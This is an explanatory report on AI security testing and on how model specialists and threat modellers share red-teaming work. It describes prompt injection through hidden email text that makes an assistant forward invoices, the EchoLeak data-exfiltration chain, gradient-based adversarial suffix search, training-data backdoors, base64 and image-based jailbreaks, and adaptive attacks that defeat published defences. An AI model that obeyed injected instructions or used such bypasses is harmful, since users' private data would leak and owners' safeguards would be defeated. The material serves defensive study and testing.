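# How AI security testing divides work between model specialists and threat modellers

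## What are the two kinds of expertise, and why does an AI system call for both?

AI security testing means attacking an AI system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a hostile attacker finds them. The work draws on knowledge of the model, which is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and knowledge of attackers, including who would want to break into the system, what they would be after and how they would get in. These two kinds of expertise developed in different fields, and testers often know one much better than the other.

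### A model inside ordinary software

An assistant that summarises a user's email looks like one product to the user, but it combines a large language model with several pieces of ordinary software. One program fetches the messages using a permission the user granted, adds them to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends everything to the model. The model returns text, which more software filters, formats and displays, perhaps turning a web address into a clickable link. If the assistant can also draft replies or search old files, still more code acts on the model's output. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), most AI systems are built this way, with one or more models wrapped in many layers of traditional software.

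The connection between a model and the software around it has a weakness of its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security problems in language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The developer's instruction to "summarise these messages" and a stranger's email arrive as a single run of text, so the stranger can write an email that the model treats as an instruction. The taxonomy compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

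When a model follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email, the harm depends on what the surrounding software lets it do. If the model can only show a paragraph to the user, the result is mostly a nuisance. If it can also search the whole mailbox and send messages, the stranger could use it to steal private email. Testing needs both kinds of expertise because someone who studies only the model will not see those permissions, while a software specialist may not realise how easily the model follows instructions in the text it reads.

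### What each tester knows

A model specialist is a tester who understands the model's training, its weights (the numbers that training produced), its gradients (which show how small changes to an input or a weight would shift the output), its internal activations and its typical failures. When testing the email assistant, this person first asks what input would make the model do something its developers did not intend. Experience with ordinary software only partly prepares a tester for that question. People can read source code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that a model often fails in ways nobody predicted and that its internals seldom explain why. Models are also partly random. Microsoft warned security professionals in 2023 that a prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the prompt is harmless.

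A threat modeller is an expert in working out who would attack a system, what they would be after and which route they would take. Threat modellers usually have a background in security engineering. For the email assistant, they first ask who would want something from that mailbox and what the easiest way to get it would be. A thief might want password-reset messages, and a business rival might want a draft contract. Neither cares whether the way in is through the model, a stolen login or a badly configured file server. As Sinha and colleagues put it, attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI.

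A threat modeller typically produces a threat model, an explicit statement of the attacker's goals, resources and access, and of the assets and boundaries at stake. In one threat model for the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who has no account and no access to the model's weights, but who can send the user email and wants to read the user's other messages. In another, the attacker might be the user, who wants help writing fraudulent letters. These threat models call for quite different tests, and a team that has not written down which it is using can spend weeks on the wrong tests.

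Both labels describe knowledge. They are not standard job titles, and one person can have both kinds.

The argument that an AI system needs both kinds of expertise rests on how these systems are built. Sinha and colleagues present it as a position, and they acknowledge an opposing view that AI and conventional software are fundamentally different and that each deserves testing focused on its own problems. Even under that view, both the mailbox permissions and the model still need to be examined. The remaining dispute is whether the same team should do both.

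### The vocabulary of an attack

Red teaming is testing in which the testers play the adversary. A red team for the email assistant might open an ordinary outside account and try to reach the user's messages by sending mail. Professional red teams first agree on rules of engagement with the system's owner, including scope, permitted methods, legal protection and reporting. For the email assistant, these rules would cover whose mailbox the testers may attack and what they must do with any private messages they find.

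White-box access is access to a model's weights and internal computations, and black-box access is access only to its inputs and outputs. A company that runs the email assistant on its own copy of a model can give testers white-box access, while a company that rents the model over the internet may be able to give only black-box access. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, explain that a white-box test shows the worst case, which is what an attacker who knew everything could do. They add that a black-box attacker always knows something, since anyone can guess what task a system performs and roughly what data it learned from. The stranger who emails our user may have less access than a black-box tester, because she can put text in front of the model but may never see its output. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of control, over a resource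 that the model takes in, as a separate capability.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, as when a user persuades the email assistant to write a convincing fraud letter. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, and the user need not do anything wrong. For example, a stranger sends an email containing white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and also recognise a direct form in which the user types the overriding instruction.

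Developers try to stop both with guardrails, which are filters that check inputs or outputs and are often models themselves. A guardrail on the email assistant might scan incoming mail for text that looks like commands, or hold back a summary that contains a suspicious link.

A chained exploit uses two or more weaknesses in sequence to reach its goal. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a real case resembling the email assistant example, in which researchers got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with one malicious email and no click from the user. The email got past an injection filter and then a check on links, and then used an approved Microsoft address to carry the data away. Such an assistant is supposed to receive mail and retrieve documents that the user may open, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each component in a case like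 this can look legitimate in isolation. This raises a concern about separate testing, in which different teams assess the model and the surrounding software and share neither findings nor a threat model.

### Two traditions

Red teaming began as a military exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts its history with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be right if the colours are older than the phrase. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, began using red teams to test classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of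 experts for particular security problems. According to Majumdar and colleagues, after the attacks of September 2001 the work widened from isolated technical tests to whole organisations, including their physical security and whether staff could be deceived.

A cyber red team imitates real attackers against an organisation's software, networks and people. The official American definition, in NIST's *red team* glossary entry, describes a group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise and shows the defenders what works, but it does not mention AI models.

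The other tradition, adversarial machine learning, started with email too. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up weights assigned to the words in a message. A few well-chosen changes could fool them and leave the message readable. Spammers were learning the same thing in practice. They misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an image, which text classifiers couldn't read. Defenders then used software to extract the text from images, and spammers added visual noise to make that harder.

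Spammers need some feel for how the classifier weighs evidence to choose words that will get an email past it, but they can switch to pictures just by noticing that an email can carry a picture and that the filter only reads text. They moved between the two kinds of trick as it suited them.

The field gained wider attention in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network misidentify an image. Many later papers treat that as the start of the field, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception that led newcomers to keep rediscovering known results. They also describe an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and capability to manipulate its data. So model specialists from this tradition do have threat models, but these centre on the classifier and describe an attacker who alters the training data or the input. They don't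 cover an attacker who guesses an administrator's password.

By 2018 the two lines of research were in contact. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how people might misuse AI, named adversarial machine learning as one of two areas of AI security that seemed especially suited to red-team exercises. It cited a 2017 competition in attacking and defending classifiers as a step toward such exercises. Microsoft founded its AI red team the same year. Even so, the two research literatures still barely overlap.

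### What people mean by "AI red teaming"

The phrase gained a second meaning when chatbots arrived. Anyone can attack a chatbot by typing. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early project in which Anthropic, an AI developer, told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON and the White House co-hosted a public contest in which thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into misbehaviour, such as insisting on a wrong answer to a sum or giving away a fake credit card number.

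CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected to the label. It argued that this kind of prompting is closer to stress-testing software than to what cyber red teams do, and that it leaves out model theft, tampering with training data and every AI system that does not take typed language. The objection to the word seems right, but the prompting is still useful as an accessible way to find out what a chatbot will do, which is also how CSET describes it.

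Broad definitions have since tried to cover both meanings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and *STAR* (2024) uses the same wording for its own method of testing language models. Practice is at least as broad. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The targets ranged from chat windows to deployed agents (systems that take actions with software tools), and the human testers ranged from lay people to security practitioners. The review excluded cybersecurity red teaming as a different field, so even this wide range covers only one of the two meanings.

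An AI red team attacks an AI model or a product built on one, and the scope of its work varies between organisations. "We red-teamed the email assistant" may mean that ten people spent an afternoon asking it for offensive jokes, or that a team planted hostile emails and tried to extract a contract from the mailbox.

The ambiguity also makes measurements unreliable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of attacks that testers judge successful. In their invented example, a new jailbreak method succeeds in 65% of attempts and an older one in 40%. Whether the new method is better depends on a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests an attacker might make, and the attacker's conditions (constraints, resources and information). If these differ between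 the two tests, the percentages measure different things. They write that probabilistic threat models like this have been central to influential work on machine-learning security but remain largely absent from AI red teaming.

### Security testing and safety testing

Some of the confusion arises because security testing and safety testing have different purposes. Security testing looks for ways an attacker can harm the system or its users, while safety testing looks for harm from the model's output, whether or not an attacker is present. If a planted email makes the assistant send out the user's invoices, that is a security failure, whereas if nobody attacks the assistant but it gets the dose wrong when summarising a doctor's message, that is a safety failure.

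Jailbreaks involve both kinds of expertise. The user is the attacker, and the victim may be a third person, such as someone who receives a fraudulent letter the model wrote. Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaks in a security taxonomy. They list the familiar attacker goals of disrupting a system, corrupting what it does and extracting private information, and add another for generative AI, which is getting round the owner's restrictions to misuse the system.

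Many teams now do both kinds of testing, because the trick that makes the assistant leak an invoice may also make it write abuse, and the same guardrail may be meant to stop both. Microsoft uses "AI red teaming" to cover both kinds, and its testers act as ordinary users as well as malicious ones, which testers in a traditional security exercise mostly do not do. Doing both makes a team harder to staff, because safety questions can require people who are neither model specialists nor threat modellers. Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists for psychosocial harms, and chemists or virologists where the model might help someone build weapons.

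## Which testing tasks need a model specialist, and which need a threat modeller?

Attacks on the model itself need a model specialist. Most other parts of an assessment rely on a threat modeller, including deciding what to attack and how much a finding matters. Most stages involve both, though.

### An assessment from start to finish

*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes how testers survey an AI system, attack it and write up the results. Sinha and colleagues cover the agreement with the system's owner and the disclosure of findings. Neither publication assigns these stages to model specialists or threat modellers, so the expertise column below is a judgement based on what each task involves.

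| Stage | What testers do | Expertise | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and rules of engagement | Agree with the owner on targets, methods, legal protection and reporting | Mostly threat modeller; a model specialist says what access the model tests require | The scope omits the route an attacker would take, or the test damages live data |
| Threat modelling | Write down who would attack, for what, and with what access | Threat modeller; a model specialist lists the ways the model can fail | Testers spend weeks on attacks nobody would make |
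| Reconnaissance | List the models, data sources, software libraries and interfaces, and what outsiders can learn about them | Threat modeller for software and accounts; model specialist for model versions and training data | Nobody tests the component that everyone forgot |
| Attacks on the model | Look for jailbreaks, prompt injections, backdoors and leaks of training data | Model specialist | Testers mistake the failure of a standard tool for a strong defence |
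| Attacks on the surrounding software | Probe permissions, logins, file handling and filters | Threat modeller | An ordinary software flaw hands over what the model refused to give |
| Severity rating | Estimate how often an attack works and what it would cost the owner | Both, with the owner | A shocking output outranks a quiet leak |
| Reporting | Document the attack, the evidence and possible fixes, and warn others with the same flaw | Both | Developers block one prompt and consider the matter closed |
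| Retesting | Attack the repaired system again | Both | The old prompts fail and a new wording works |

During scoping, the parties also choose which copy of the system to attack. Harguess and Ward note that penetration testers, who try to exploit weaknesses in an agreed part of a system, usually work on a replica so that they do not corrupt a live model or expose users' data. The email assistant's replica needs a realistic mailbox and the same permissions as the real product, which a threat modeller can check. It also needs the same model version and standing instructions, and a model specialist is more likely to notice if these differ.

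Reconnaissance starts with an inventory that Harguess and Ward call an AI bill of materials. It lists the training data, the models and their versions, where the models run and the programs that connect to them. The inventory might show that the assistant relies on an old software library with a known flaw, or that some training data came from a supplier nobody had checked. Testers then compare the list with catalogues of known attacks and scan for matching weaknesses. An assessment that stops there finds known problems cheaply, but Harguess and Ward warn that it won't show how an attacker could combine them or how bad the result would be.

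Attacks on the surrounding software can succeed without touching the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Microsoft's AI red team. The team found that an AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. A malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal resources closed to outsiders, and could give the attacker extra privileges. A tester who only wrote prompts would have missed this flaw. The service's owner fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

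Reporting is harder for models than for ordinary software because many model weaknesses have no known fix. Developers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small code change, but image classifiers still misread adversarial images after more than a decade of research. Sinha and colleagues advise testers to report an unfixable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate entry under it, and to recommend protections around the model. The report on the email assistant would then list "follows instructions in incoming mail" as the class and the white-text email as one entry. Other developers may need the warning too. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

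Retesting with the old attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reported that a fixed, published set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attack to the defence and succeeded 96% of the time. A repair can also make the assistant worse at ordinary tasks. When the same researchers put PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed fell from 74% to 39%. A retest therefore has to include the assistant's normal work as well as new attacks.

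### Tasks that need knowledge of the model

The clearest case for a model specialist is gradient-based search for adversarial inputs. The tester looks for a few extra tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that push the model towards a chosen output. Call the original request x, the added tokens a and the target output y. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible by changing a:

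L(a) = −log p(y | x, a)

Here p(y | x, a) is the probability that the model outputs y given x and a. The model generates one token at a time, so this probability is the chance of the first token of y, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with. L is about 13.8 when the target output has a one-in-a-million chance, and falls to about 0.7 if the added tokens raise that chance to one half.

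With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million ways to change just one token, and trying them all would take two million runs of the model. The gradient of L estimates which changes are promising. Software computes it by working backwards through the model's weights, so the method needs white-box access. A tester who sees only the model's text can't compute the gradient and usually can't compute L either, because the text doesn't reveal the probabilities. Some services return probabilities, which lets a tester measure L, but she still has to guess what to change.

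Even with the weights, the search takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues report that one standard method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token addition. They also consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. A tester who lacks the target's weights can run the search on a model whose weights she has and try the result on the target, since some adversarial inputs work on both. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists such transferred attacks among the techniques that require only queries to the target.

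A model specialist also knows when a failed attack is poor evidence that a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seemed to protect classifiers from adversarial inputs. Some had only made the gradients useless to standard search methods and left the classifier as easy to fool as before. The researchers used techniques designed for this problem to circumvent seven of the nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. A tester who ran only a standard tool would have recorded those seven as strong.

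An attacker who can poison a model's training data may plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Casper and colleagues report that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors. A tester would have to find the trigger by chance among a vast number of possible inputs. Harguess and Ward suggest scanning the training data for anomalies. That requires a model specialist, but a threat modeller has to work out who could have tampered with the data. If the email assistant's developer trains it further on users' emails, every stranger who emails a user contributes to the training data.

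Extraction tests check what an outsider can recover from a model by querying it. The target may be passages of training data that the model memorised, such as private letters, or the model's parameters, which an attacker would try to reproduce from its answers. A model specialist can design the queries and judge whether a convincing letter was memorised or made up. The threat modeller should first ask whether anyone would go to that trouble. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) argues that models and training data that can be stolen through careful queries are even more vulnerable to someone hacking the computers that store them. This is a reason to check the servers first, but secure servers don't stop a model from revealing private letters in its answers.

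The last group of tasks involves inspecting or altering the model itself. A specialist can examine internal activations to study which mechanisms produce a bad output, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability resurfaces. Casper and colleagues argue that these methods support stronger conclusions about what knowledge a model contains than its answers alone do. But a model's internals seldom explain its failures, so an inspection that finds nothing doesn't rule out a problem.

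### Working backwards from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues organise their attacks with an ontology, a fixed set of categories for describing how a system can fail. In this ontology, the system is the complete model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques are the methods the actor uses at each stage. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

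In one example, the actor is a scammer who sends an email containing a prompt injection, which makes an email assistant show the user a malicious link. The weakness is that the model confuses data with instructions. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software on the user's computer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, the last item in that description, and work backwards, because they have found this more likely to produce findings that matter in the real world. Testers ask what the system can do and where people use it, then choose a harm and look for ways it could happen. Where people use the system matters because the same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

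For the email assistant, suppose the harm is that a business rival obtains a draft contract. The threat modeller identifies the rival as an outsider who can email the user but has no account, and lists the ways the rival could get the contract. The rival could steal the user's password or find the contract on a badly configured file server. Neither path involves the model, so testers with a security background test both. The assistant could also email the contract to the rival, or put its text into a web address that the user's device then loads.

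A model specialist tests first when an attack begins with the model following a stranger's instructions. For an email assistant, she tests whether hidden instructions in an email can make the model find a contract and pass it on, how often this works, and whether different wording gets past the guardrail. The threat modeller then checks whether the surrounding software lets the assistant send mail without the user's approval, and whether it checks the recipient's address. If the user must approve all outgoing mail, it matters much less whether the model follows the hidden instructions. The two have to rate the severity together, because each has tested only part of the attack.

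If the model specialist had started with attacks, she might have spent the week making the assistant write insulting summaries. That flaw could be worth fixing, but finding it wouldn't tell the owner whether the contract was safe. The advice to start from impact rests on one team's experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare that team with teams that start from attacks. Testers who follow the advice will also look only for harms they have thought of, so some open-ended probing of the model is a sensible addition.

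### Do real attackers compute gradients?

If attackers rarely use gradients, an owner with a small budget might do without the most specialised model tests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence. It studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers and sent uncertain cases to human analysts.

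In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to collect 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool a classifier. The tricks were simple, and some pages used several. A typical example was a login page that asked for a "Passwrd". The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16.

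Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how anyone made these pages without asking the attackers. Another weakness is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A skilled attacker using gradients would aim to make the detector confidently report a harmless site, and a page that did so would not have reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks were common and often worked, but it provides weaker evidence about whether anyone was using more sophisticated ones.

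Their account of Facebook's spam defences gives a better reason to expect few attackers to compute gradients. Facebook checks whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine and whether its activity looks normal before a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught him, and rapid repeated attempts set off the first one. He therefore can't query the classifier freely and see its verdict, as research papers often assume an attacker can.

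The study also covers a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and a deep knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably with an automated tool. But the winners took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did, and the fourth team's approach probably took little human effort. Attackers care about total cost, and an expert's time is often the largest part of it.

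Microsoft's experience with newer systems supports the same conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one test, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused a typed request for help with something illegal, but often complied when the testers placed the same kind of request on an image. They add that gradient methods take a lot of computing power and need access that most commercial systems don't give. This is evidence about what works for testers, and the team prefers simple attacks because it expects real attackers to use them. The team doesn't report how often each kind of method succeeded.

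*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that watches network traffic for intruders. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does add reasons specific to the field. Outsiders can't query these detectors, and traffic measurements depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting the others.

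All of this concerns systems whose owners keep the model private. Anyone can download an open-source model and compute its gradients. Sinha and colleagues note that the developers of such a model must plan for attackers with full white-box access and can't fix a flaw in copies that people already have. If the email assistant runs on an open-source model, an attacker can develop a malicious email on her own computer before she sends it. Whether gradients matter therefore depends on the threat model. The claim that attackers rarely use them is plausible for a closed model behind several other defences, although nobody has shown it directly.

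### Why testers might use methods that attackers don't

A tester has a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for years, so methods that find weaknesses quickly may be worth using even if no attacker would use them. This is part of the case Casper and colleagues made for white-box access in January 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models generally had little more than black-box access. They argue that white-box attacks are more efficient and find unusual failures more reliably, and that there are stronger grounds for confidence in a model that withstands them.

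Black-box results can mislead. If an email assistant refuses a request, a black-box tester can't tell whether the model itself refused or a guardrail blocked the request, which matters when the developer later replaces the guardrail. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Gradients may matter less than this argument suggests if guessing works nearly as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. The researchers used gradients to find which parts of an input to change. They assume that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy, but would pick changes at random and keep the best. If so, gradients mainly save effort, and an owner who tests with them also learns something about a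 patient attacker who doesn't use them. The researchers also found that trying more candidates at each step soon brought little improvement, because the gradient had already identified the important places.

White-box access to the model, including its weights, equips a model specialist, but a threat modeller needs to know how developers built and deployed the system. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box access". It includes source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. For the email assistant, it would include the list of permissions and the rules for outgoing mail.

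Black-box tests have the advantage of examining the product as people will use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and its results match how that system behaves in practice. A white-box test might show that the assistant's model will follow hidden instructions, but only a test of the whole product can show whether an email carrying those instructions reaches the model and whether the contract is leaked. The two positions are compatible, since a tester with white-box access can also run black-box tests.

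### People against automated attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published newer evidence on how much gradients add. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, filters and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. The researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work on each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

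The researchers used a gradient-based attack on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time. An automated attack that learned from feedback and needed no gradients reached 98% on the same defence. Against the other 11, they used automated attacks without gradients and, for many, human attackers as well. The results show that testers can break a wide range of defences without gradients, but the researchers tried gradients too rarely to conclude that they are useless.

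These attacks also used information that the stranger who emails our user doesn't have. One of the automated methods was given a description of each defence, and another received the confidence score that a filter assigned to each attempt. Knowing how a defence works seems to have mattered much more than access to gradients, and that knowledge is the model specialist's area of expertise.

The comparison between people and machines came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an AI agent would encounter while working in a simulated office or booking simulated travel, and they could watch how it reacted. In 29 scenarios, the researchers compared the contestants with an automated search that proposed attacks and improved them over up to 800 queries. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search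 succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison of 100% with 69% favours people because it sets a crowd's combined score against a single run of the search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect that running the search several times would improve its results. The models also date from 2025, and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose attacks, so a newer model might close or reverse the gap.

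The contest doesn't show which kind of expertise helped. Its participants ranged from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and the researchers did not sort them into model specialists and security specialists. The contest also set the attacker's goal in advance, so it didn't test the part of the job that a threat modeller does. The results support using people alongside automated attacks on a model, but they don't show how many of those people should be model specialists and how many should be security specialists.

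### Judgements that neither tester can make alone

Suppose a planted email makes the assistant send out an invoice in 5% of attempts. How serious that is depends first on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 59. An attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand employees should expect about 50 successes.

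The model specialist can say whether the attempts are independent. If the 5% comes from randomness in the model's output, sending the same email again may work. If it comes from differences between mailboxes, the attack may work every time on one user in twenty and never on the others. The threat modeller knows whether a mail filter would block the sender after the third message, and whether the attacker needs a particular victim or any will do. The owner has to supply what a lost invoice costs the company, because neither of them can. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include both the attacker's and the defender's costs, since an attack that costs more than it earns is unlikely to happen.

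Testing can also miss an attack that rarely works. Twenty attempts at an attack that works 5% of the time will produce no successes in 36% of cases. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for automated security tests, therefore lets users choose how many times to repeat each test. More repetitions take more computing time, so someone has to decide how rare a failure is worth testing for.

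Automated grading adds its own errors. Lempinen and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each jailbreak succeeded, and its judgments were right 92% of the time. If a grader were wrong in 8% of cases, whether or not the attack worked, then in 1,000 attempts with 50 real successes it would correctly flag 46 successes and wrongly flag 76 failures. The measured success rate would be about 12% instead of 5%, and most of the flagged cases would be false. When the true rate is low, a person needs to check the flagged cases before anyone argues about severity.

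Attack success rates well under 5% can matter. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, one defence repeated the user's request to the model after any untrusted text. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of contestants' submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with this defence, but hundreds of people were trying, and a thief who wants the contract needs only one success.

Deciding whether an attack is worth testing can also take both kinds of knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may understand a harmful request in base64, but a small one, which they call "capability constrained", may not, so testing the small model for this attack would probably waste time. Greater ability can also increase risk in less obvious ways. The larger Microsoft Phi-3 models they tested generally followed instructions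 better, which may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

The model specialist can find out in an afternoon whether the email assistant's model can read malicious instructions encoded in base64. If it can't, she should ask the threat modeller whether another program decodes attachments before the model sees them. If one does, she should keep the attack in the test plan, because the model's limitation offers no protection and a filter that examined only the encoded text may have let the instructions through.

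Model specialists and threat modellers both lack the expertise to judge some findings, such as what looks like a dangerous chemical procedure. In several operations, neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor a language model could judge the output reliably, so the team called in subject experts.

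## How do organisations staff AI security testing?

Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA each have a permanent team for attacking AI systems. The British and American governments also have their own testers, and companies without an in-house team can hire a security firm. Most of these organisations combine model specialists with threat modellers, either in one team or in neighbouring teams. Nearly all the public information comes from the organisations themselves, so it is better evidence of who does the testing than of how well they do it.

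### Microsoft's mixed team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red teams. The founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, began in the traditional way by bringing together cybersecurity experts, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, which Microsoft published in July 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team at first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that would fool classifiers. The work therefore required some knowledge of models from the start, even though the people came from security.

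Siva Kumar writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that his team got access to OpenAI's GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and found that its existing tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked. The team also had to reconsider who the attacker was, because it had been preparing for skilled hackers and hostile governments, and now a teenager with no technical ability could get a model to produce something harmful.

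Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from across Microsoft in studying whether generative AI could cause harm even when nobody intended it. Ray reports that the two groups began working together and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar also mentions experts in bioweapons and social psychology, and says that team members speak 17 languages between them. The team includes people with Ivy League degrees, people who never finished college, military veterans and people who have been in prison.

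The added specialists are mainly useful for safety testing. In some tests, the team poses as a distressed user, such as someone grieving a relative or thinking about self-harm, and judges whether the chatbot's replies could make things worse. Psychologists, sociologists and medical experts are helping to write guidelines for these tests. The team also tested the model Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Its developers had done the later stages of training only in English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Published descriptions of the team give much more detail about its range of backgrounds than about how many members know how a model works inside.

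Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations, or roughly 20 a year, covering over 100 products. It sorts products into models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and systems, which build a model into an assistant, plugin or other application. Our email assistant would be a system, and the language model it relies on could be a separate product with its own test. In 2021 most of the work was application security. Safety's share grew after that, but the testers kept looking for ways to steal data, expose passwords and run their own code on Microsoft's computers.

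The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it wrote PyRIT, an open-source program that generates variations of a prompt, runs published attack methods and scores the replies. A tester with a security background can use PyRIT to run attacks that model specialists devised, but may still need a model specialist to explain why an attack failed.

The red team finds risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. Ray describes a step in between, where the red team passes an issue to the Responsible AI Measurement Team to work out how serious it is. If the red team got the email assistant to obey one hidden instruction, the measurement team might measure how often that happens across thousands of emails, and the product team might then require the user to approve outgoing mail. It isn't clear that every finding goes through all these steps, since some, such as a flaw in an outdated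 video library, need an update more than a measurement.

This arrangement separates the testers from the product's developers, who might be tempted to go easy on their own work. Microsoft guarded against narrow repairs to its Phi-3 models by having the red team attack each repaired version and the developers repair it again.

Microsoft has since begun seeking expertise outside the company, and in July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can have all the specialist knowledge, languages and regional understanding that testing now requires. EXTRA consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can take part directly in Microsoft's tests.

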